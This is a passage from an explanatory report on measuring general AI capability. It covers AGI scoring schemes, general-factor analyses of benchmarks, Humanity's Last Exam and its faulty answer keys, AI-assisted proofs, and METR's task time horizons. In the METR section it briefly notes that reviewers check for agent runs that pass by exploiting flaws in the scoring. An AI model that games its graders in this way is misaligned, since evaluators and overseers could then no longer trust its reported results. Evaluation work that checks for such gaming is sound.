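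The zero depends on how one divides up the mind. The version of the theory with 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues separate them, as some newer versions do. If they had combined the two, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 for long-term memory and had no zeros. The geometric mean of the nine remaining abilities would have been about 54 per cent instead of 0, so this measure depends more on how the abilities are grouped than on the model's performance.

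Whether a general mind can completely lack an ability seems to depend on the ability. Someone born deaf might score close to zero on auditory processing, but a formula that therefore put their general intelligence at zero would be absurd, because they can get much of the same information through other senses. A person who cannot form new memories may still reason and talk well, and few people would call them unintelligent, but they could not learn a new job. By the same reasoning, a model without memory storage can be intelligent and still fall short of AGI, if AGI means having the versatility of an ordinary adult.

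None of these averages can make that distinction, because they treat all ten abilities alike. A more promising approach is to ask which abilities each task needs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates abilities with soft-min pooling, a rule under which success depends mostly on the weakest of the abilities a task requires. For example, poor hearing would not hinder a bookkeeper who works from written records, but poor memory could ruin a month-long project.

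### Do AI systems have a general factor?

Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities in their AGI score from a theory with a general factor at the top, but they did not check whether AI systems have such a factor. Krakauer did check, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis covers the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

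Models that did well on one of these benchmarks tended to do well on all of them. A single factor explained 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in people, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77 per cent. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained 66 per cent. They preferred to call this factor general *achievement*, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems.

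The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. Across four benchmarks, the factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He suggests that AI is starting to specialise. But he acknowledges that the last group, with just four models, is too small to confirm anything, and when he added models one at a time to all the earlier ones, the factor always explained more than 90 per cent.

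He also removed the general factor from the five benchmark scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation, but some of the negative correlation results from the method itself. The factor weights the five scores almost equally, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary equally. Better evidence of specialisation is that competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate science, and arithmetic with programming.

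A general factor describes how scores vary across a group, so even a strong one would not show that any of these models is generally intelligent. A group of weak models could have one too. It can also miss a weakness that all the models share. If every model scores zero for memory storage, those scores don't vary and so can't affect the factor. AI systems can therefore have a stronger general factor than people and also a more uneven profile of abilities.

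The research group Epoch AI makes practical use of the fact that benchmark scores rise together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability value *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the steepness is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and one 30 points above it about 95. A program adjusts all the values to fit the known scores as closely as possible. The models do not all have to take the same tests. If one model took an old benchmark and a newer one, and another took the newer one and a very recent one, the shared benchmark puts both models on the same scale. This helps when benchmarks saturate every few months.

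The scale has no natural zero and no point marked AGI. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which gave Claude Mythos Preview a score of 159.2 in April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The method also assumes that one dimension is enough to describe a model's ability, so a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else gets a middling score that describes neither its mathematics nor its other abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a simpler index, which combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis has retired several older evaluations.

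### Human tests applied to machines

A test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine. Vocabulary is a good guide to a person's intelligence partly because people work out the meaning of most words from context, which takes some reasoning. A model's training data contains thousands of examples of almost every word, so the model's vocabulary may reflect little more than how much text it was trained on. Repeating a long list of digits is hard for people and gives some measure of their working memory, but ordinary software can do it perfectly without being intelligent.

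Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, but the researchers say this need not be true of AI, so they give such reasoning only ten points, the same as every other ability. They treat a good result on Raven's matrices as evidence of abstract reasoning, not of overall intelligence. They used private sets of these puzzles, and recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers.

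This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for applying the theory to AI. Psychologists identified the theory's broad abilities from correlations between people's scores. If those correlations may not hold for AI, the evidence that makes the theory the best validated account of human intelligence does not carry over. The theory still provides a well-chosen list of things that adults can do. That is useful because the definition is about whether an AI can match an adult, not whether its abilities are organised like a person's. Aguilera Briones also thinks it helps that psychologists drew up the theory without AI in mind, because a developer cannot pass by picking the abilities its model already has. He notes, though, that the definition does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. A model could pass every test in its familiar form and still do badly when the circumstances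 change.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 also has ten parts, but it divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Learning and metacognition become faculties in their own right. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

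Burnell and colleagues would also rank the system on each faculty against a large, demographically representative sample of adults, who would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly award points for reaching a fixed threshold instead. In Burnell and colleagues' proposal, the tasks would be private, and an independent party would check them. Access to tools matters because if a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, and comparing it with people working from memory would be unfair.

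They propose no overall score, so they do not need to decide how much weight to give a weakness. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Only half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, and fewer still are above it on all ten, so a system that met the second standard would be more evenly capable than most people.

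The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems, and DeepMind does not seem to have published one for a real model. Several faculties lacked good tests, so in March Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest to create them for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One of the four grand prizes went to a test called GAUGE, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). GAUGE checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, and its creators ran it on eight leading models.

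*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* comes closest to providing a set of real profiles. It compares several AI systems on its own list of eight abilities. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but all the systems had much the same strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. So the unevenness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in OpenAI's models is not limited to that company, although these August results predate the best models of the autumn.

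On 24 November DeepMind released a test of a different kind of unevenness. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes 544 simple, everyday prompts that check whether a model gets easy questions right every time. DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes for finding more such tasks that leading models still get wrong.

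## Examinations and open problems: expert knowledge and new proofs

Unlike DeepMind's everyday prompts, Humanity's Last Exam consists mostly of questions that only a specialist could answer. It has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models had more or less mastered the older exams. One question asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology, and another is about the forces on a block that slides along a rail with a rod attached. The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, so a program can mark them against a key.

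Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* by inviting questions from experts around the world. They put each question to several leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. They report that some 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Two rounds of review cut these to 2,500. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested on the full set, scored 8 per cent.

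That first score had to be low because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer at the time, so the rise since then is more informative. By February 2026 the record was 48.4 per cent, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 53 per cent in June. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 had tools, which can raise a score, so part of the last increase may come from the test setup.

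Live Science reports that human experts score around 90 per cent, but only in their own fields. Nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so a person taking the whole exam would surely score far lower than the best models now do.

### Leaked questions and wrong answers

The exam's questions are public, so contamination is a worry. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes two precautions the organisers took. They looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, checked these by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find online. They also kept back a private set. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. Neither precaution helps if a model can search the web during the test and find the published answers, so testers have to block those pages.

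Wrong answer keys are a less obvious problem, and the organisers made it worse by keeping only questions that the models failed. A model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is mistaken. If experts had sent in 70,000 questions and got 5 per cent of the answers wrong, almost all of those 3,500 faulty questions would have gone on to review, making up more than a quarter of the 13,000 that did.

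Reviewers caught some of the errors but apparently missed many. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

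Their numbers may somewhat overstate the original exam's faults. The researchers work for Alibaba, which develops its own models, and their experts could see what various models had answered. If the experts sometimes deferred to the models, that would also have raised scores. Human experts would be unlikely to get 90 per cent on an exam with this many serious faults, so a good share of the faults were probably minor.

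Errors in the answer key also lower the score at which a test is saturated. If a tenth of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 90 per cent. A score of 97 per cent would strongly suggest that the model had learned the key's mistakes.

The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version, presumably largely because of such errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to it in October and describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 37 per cent, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), so HLE-Diamond still separates models well.

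In the same update, Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of its overall index to private tests or tests with hidden answers. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 takes this as a sign that some developers had been tuning their models to public questions. That may be right, but the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and the open-weight models may be worse at those.

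Scale AI acknowledges on its page that a perfect score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not "alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. The person who wrote each exam question already knew the answer.

### Olympiad problems and computer-checked proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets new problems every year, so memorised answers are much less of a concern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe gold-medal performance by leading AI systems as one of the notable developments of the previous year. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their AI systems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores, NDTV reported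 in *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

Olympiad problems are still a weak test of generality, because a specialised system can do well on them. At the 2025 contest, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, won gold and ByteDance's Seed Prover won silver, according to a timeline published by Lean. Both systems wrote their proofs in the Lean programming language.

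In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from axioms or from theorems already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, a reader can know it is valid without following the argument. But someone still has to check that the theorem in the file is the one people wanted to prove. Translating mathematics into this form used to be slow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who ran such a project, describing how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would volunteer to do one piece at a time.

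In late 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved Problem 124, one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without human help. The problem had been open for almost 30 years, and Lean confirmed the proof. However, 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025) reports that the system had proved a weaker version of the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, said that the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data. Contamination is possible even with problems listed as open, because a problem can stay on the list when nobody has noticed that it is solved.

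This explanation became much less plausible in 2026. OpenAI settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a complete version in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A month later it released 706 results. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, and they are very unlikely to have all overlooked a published answer.

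### Three proofs from autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even integers, the function is zero only at numbers whose real part is ½. That is equivalent to a statement about primes. A well-known formula estimates how many primes there are below *x*, and the hypothesis implies that its error is never much larger than the square root of *x*. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

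On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The result extends to a more general form of the hypothesis. Instead of a paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of theorems, certified the proof the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several checkers then accepted the proof itself. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's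 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of the work. He had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that worked on a simplified problem, and then found the corresponding setting for the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt led to a new result about the zeta function. By November, Alpöge was guiding the work, the model may have been better, and OpenAI had published related results on 6 October, the date when Alpöge's own timeline of the proof begins. Each of these may have helped, but it is hard to say from outside how much.

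The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, which mathematicians settled in three dimensions only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models found a proof of local smoothing on 18 October, and a Lean version followed a day later.

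VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. For a square of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a square with 20 rows, each is a sum of more than two billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand operations. The theorem is that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

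The bylines on such work don't reliably show how much people contributed. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

### Ciphers and elliptic-curve seeds

In the same months, people found that models could do things nobody had built a benchmark for, such as breaking historical ciphers. An engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

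Another open problem was the origin of the "seed" numbers from which designers generated the elliptic curves in some widely used American encryption standards. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a backdoor. An agency employee remembered that they came from a joke phrase, but people who searched for the phrase never found it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the real origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Anyone can check it by running the generator again and comparing the numbers, since a seed is far too long to match by luck.

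These cases are relevant to whether an ability can go undetected. Tomokiyo's ciphers were on a public website, but no one could have learned from benchmark scores that a model could solve most of them. People found out by trying, and it is unclear how many an earlier model could have solved if someone had tried sooner.

Expert opinion was not much help either. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said about a month earlier that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Claude itself estimated a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

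### Could a narrow system have done this?

A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist, so the major results of 2026 largely answer the contamination objection, which no exam can do. Their ideas may still draw on earlier work. Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and the models were trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, but human mathematicians also build on what they have read.

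Another objection is that companies announce their successes and rarely their failures. If they tried thousands of problems, they may have solved only the ones that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz accepts that this suspicion was reasonable for earlier results, but points out that for decades people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test that mattered.

It is harder to know how far the ability extends. A computer can check a proof automatically, which gives developers the exact feedback that ARC Prize thinks makes a domain easy to automate. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he fears includes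 building better AI. Both views allow for great strength wherever there is a reliable check, so a lot depends on how much human work has one.

Answers to the cipher and seed problems can also be checked, because the wrong key produces gibberish and the wrong theory about the seeds produces the wrong numbers. But these results show that the ability is not confined to mathematics, which is strong evidence against the idea that these are narrow systems like a chess program. Fable 5, which disproved the Jacobian conjecture, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and got 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra decoded the Napoleonic letter, learned ARC's unfamiliar games, and had the top score, 63 per cent, on a set of scientific research tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. The Riemann proof and the seed result are slightly weaker evidence of breadth in a single model,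 because both came from internal versions of Claude and outsiders don't know what special training those had.

The same generation of models still gets some easy things wrong. In DeepMind's test of everyday prompts, which includes counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, grouped the prompts into families of four and found that these models got all four right 85.8 per cent of the time. Randomly scattered errors would explain most of the drop, since a model with a 97 per cent success rate would get four out of four about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). Across all 18 models tested, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

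AI also has limits within mathematics. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its set of rational solutions is, and nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. No single record can settle whether a limit exists, since a curve of rank 32 is compatible with a limit of 33. Settling it would take a general argument, which neither AI nor mathematicians have produced.

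### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' real goal.

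For most of the history of mathematics the proxy worked well, because a person who proved a hard theorem nearly always understood why it was true and could explain it. The Riemann proof came with almost no such understanding. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" by it but said that no human yet fully understands it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician whose former student has been writing a rival proof without AI, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand himself, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

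The medallists were writing about what mathematics is for and didn't deny that the models are capable. Their statement still matters for judging generality, because finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and develop concepts that other people can use. That work is closer to open-ended research, where AI's record is weaker.

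It is still unclear whether the Riemann proof contains new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had already experimented with but never combined. The full proof looked quite different to him at first glance. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they expect a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge's account of applying Stepanov's method in a new setting sounds more like a new connection, but people will need time to read the 17 million lines and find out.

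## Time horizons: how long a task AI can finish

Unlike an exam question, a programmer's assignment may take an afternoon or a week, with many small steps, some of which go wrong and need repair. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI agents handle such work. An agent here is a model whose test setup lets it act over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. According to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, METR's researchers had noticed that agents seemed to fail less from a lack of skill at single steps than from trouble stringing many together.

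*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by how long people take to complete them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. Its 2025 set had 170 tasks. The shortest were single steps of one to 30 seconds, which METR's own staff timed. Most of the others came from a collection of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a few were hard research problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip.

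For most tasks, METR hires people, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so if one person finished in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

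METR then tries out test setups on a small practice set, picks one that suits the model, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. A program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and check that it had enough computation to finish.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, to the model's successes and failures. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length takes up the same distance. One way to write the curve is

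chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR's first result for Claude Opus 4.5 was a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the odds of success on a task of *t* minutes are (289 / *t*)ᵏ, then (289 / 27)ᵏ = 4, because an 80 per cent chance means odds of four to one. This makes *k* about 0.58, so halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. For a one-hour task, the odds are about 2.5 to one, which is a 71 per cent chance.

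The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer also can't lengthen the horizon by combining many small jobs. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

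An AI with a 50 per cent success rate may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help with only some of the tasks.

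### From minutes to more than 16 hours

| Model | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

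The first four rows are METR's estimates, published in January 2026. METR had enlarged its set to 228 tasks, which is why Opus 4.5 does slightly better here than in the example above. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

In the first version of the study, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. The January 2026 version left that long-run figure unchanged but lowered the estimated doubling time for recent models, from 165 to 131 days for those since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for those since 2024. The new estimates are equivalent to sevenfold and seventeenfold growth a year, respectively. The table broadly agrees with the 131-day figure, since the horizon grew 200-fold in the 35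 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every four and a half months.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A seventeenfold yearly increase is therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast, but no plausible choice of tasks would make a 200-fold rise small.

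### Running out of long tasks

METR can only find the task length at which a model fails half the time if it has tasks the model fails, and by early 2026 it had very few left. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. In its February progress report, a month after introducing the enlarged task set, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. It now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the organisation means it when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

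The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Paying several skilled professionals to spend days on one task is expensive, and some of them will not finish.

An ability can go unseen simply because the test is too easy to measure it. Models with true horizons of 30 hours and 300 hours would both pass nearly every task in METR's set, so the result for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound. People who want a figure for newer models have had to extrapolate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

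METR has tried two ways around the problem. One, introduced in July 2026, is the "expenditure horizon", which compares costs instead of scoring pass or fail. It is the budget at which AI agents and people achieve the same improvement. Below it, agents tend to be cheaper than people, and above it they tend to be more expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one per cent gain in speed, and stressed how uncertain this estimate was. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the higher figure would pay for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1 and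 1.5 per cent. Both are older than the leading models of the autumn.

METR also built a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The exponential growth up to Mythos Preview was therefore not just a product of the old tasks, though the new task lengths also depend on estimates.

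### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

In 2026, two AI companies published data on how often agents succeed at tasks given by the companies' own employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

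OpenAI announced in the same report that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is easier to reconcile with the records if humans direct the system fairly often.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of agents working by themselves rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

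In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records to argue that METR's curve badly overstates what AI can do at work. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Using a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, he puts the figure for Google's agents at about nine minutes. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. For newer models, Naam compares the records with estimates extrapolated from capability scores, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

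He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. This matters for his case because, as he concedes, if real-world horizons doubled as quickly as METR's, even a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of only seven doublings.

OpenAI's published percentages support him on the 80 per cent horizon but point the other way at 50 per cent. Suppose the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and a logistic curve runs through their success rates. For March, this curve crosses 50 per cent at about 50 minutes and 80 per cent at about 13 minutes. For October, it crosses them at about 2 hours 15 minutes and 16 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon has hardly moved, while the 50 per cent horizon has doubled about every five months, roughly as fast as METR's. With only two points for each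 month this is a rough calculation, especially at 80 per cent, where the curve extends far below the lengths that OpenAI reported. (Naam also gets 16 minutes, but he adjusted his figure, so the exact match is a coincidence.)

Anthropic has published no comparable records. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

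### Why success at work looks so much lower

Part of the gap arises because METR's hired testers have never seen the project before. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need 15 minutes. According to Naam, METR put the difference at up to tenfold. A tenfold correction would cut Mythos Preview's four hours to 24 minutes, not far from OpenAI's 16, but it would not close the larger gaps that Naam calculates for newer models.

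Requests at work can also be ambiguous or impossible, which shortens the 80 per cent horizon proportionally far more than the 50 per cent one. If a model had the success curve of Claude Opus 4.5 but one request in ten was impossible, it would have to succeed on 89 per cent of the possible requests to reach 80 per cent overall. That requires odds of eight to one instead of four to one. Its 80 per cent horizon would drop from 27 minutes to about eight, while its 50 per cent horizon would drop by only a third, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 15.

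If a fifth of requests were impossible to complete, the model could not reach 80 per cent success on tasks of any length, however capable it became. A constant share of such requests might therefore explain why OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has hardly risen while success on long tasks has doubled. Naam adjusted for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and found that this made little difference to his conclusions, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

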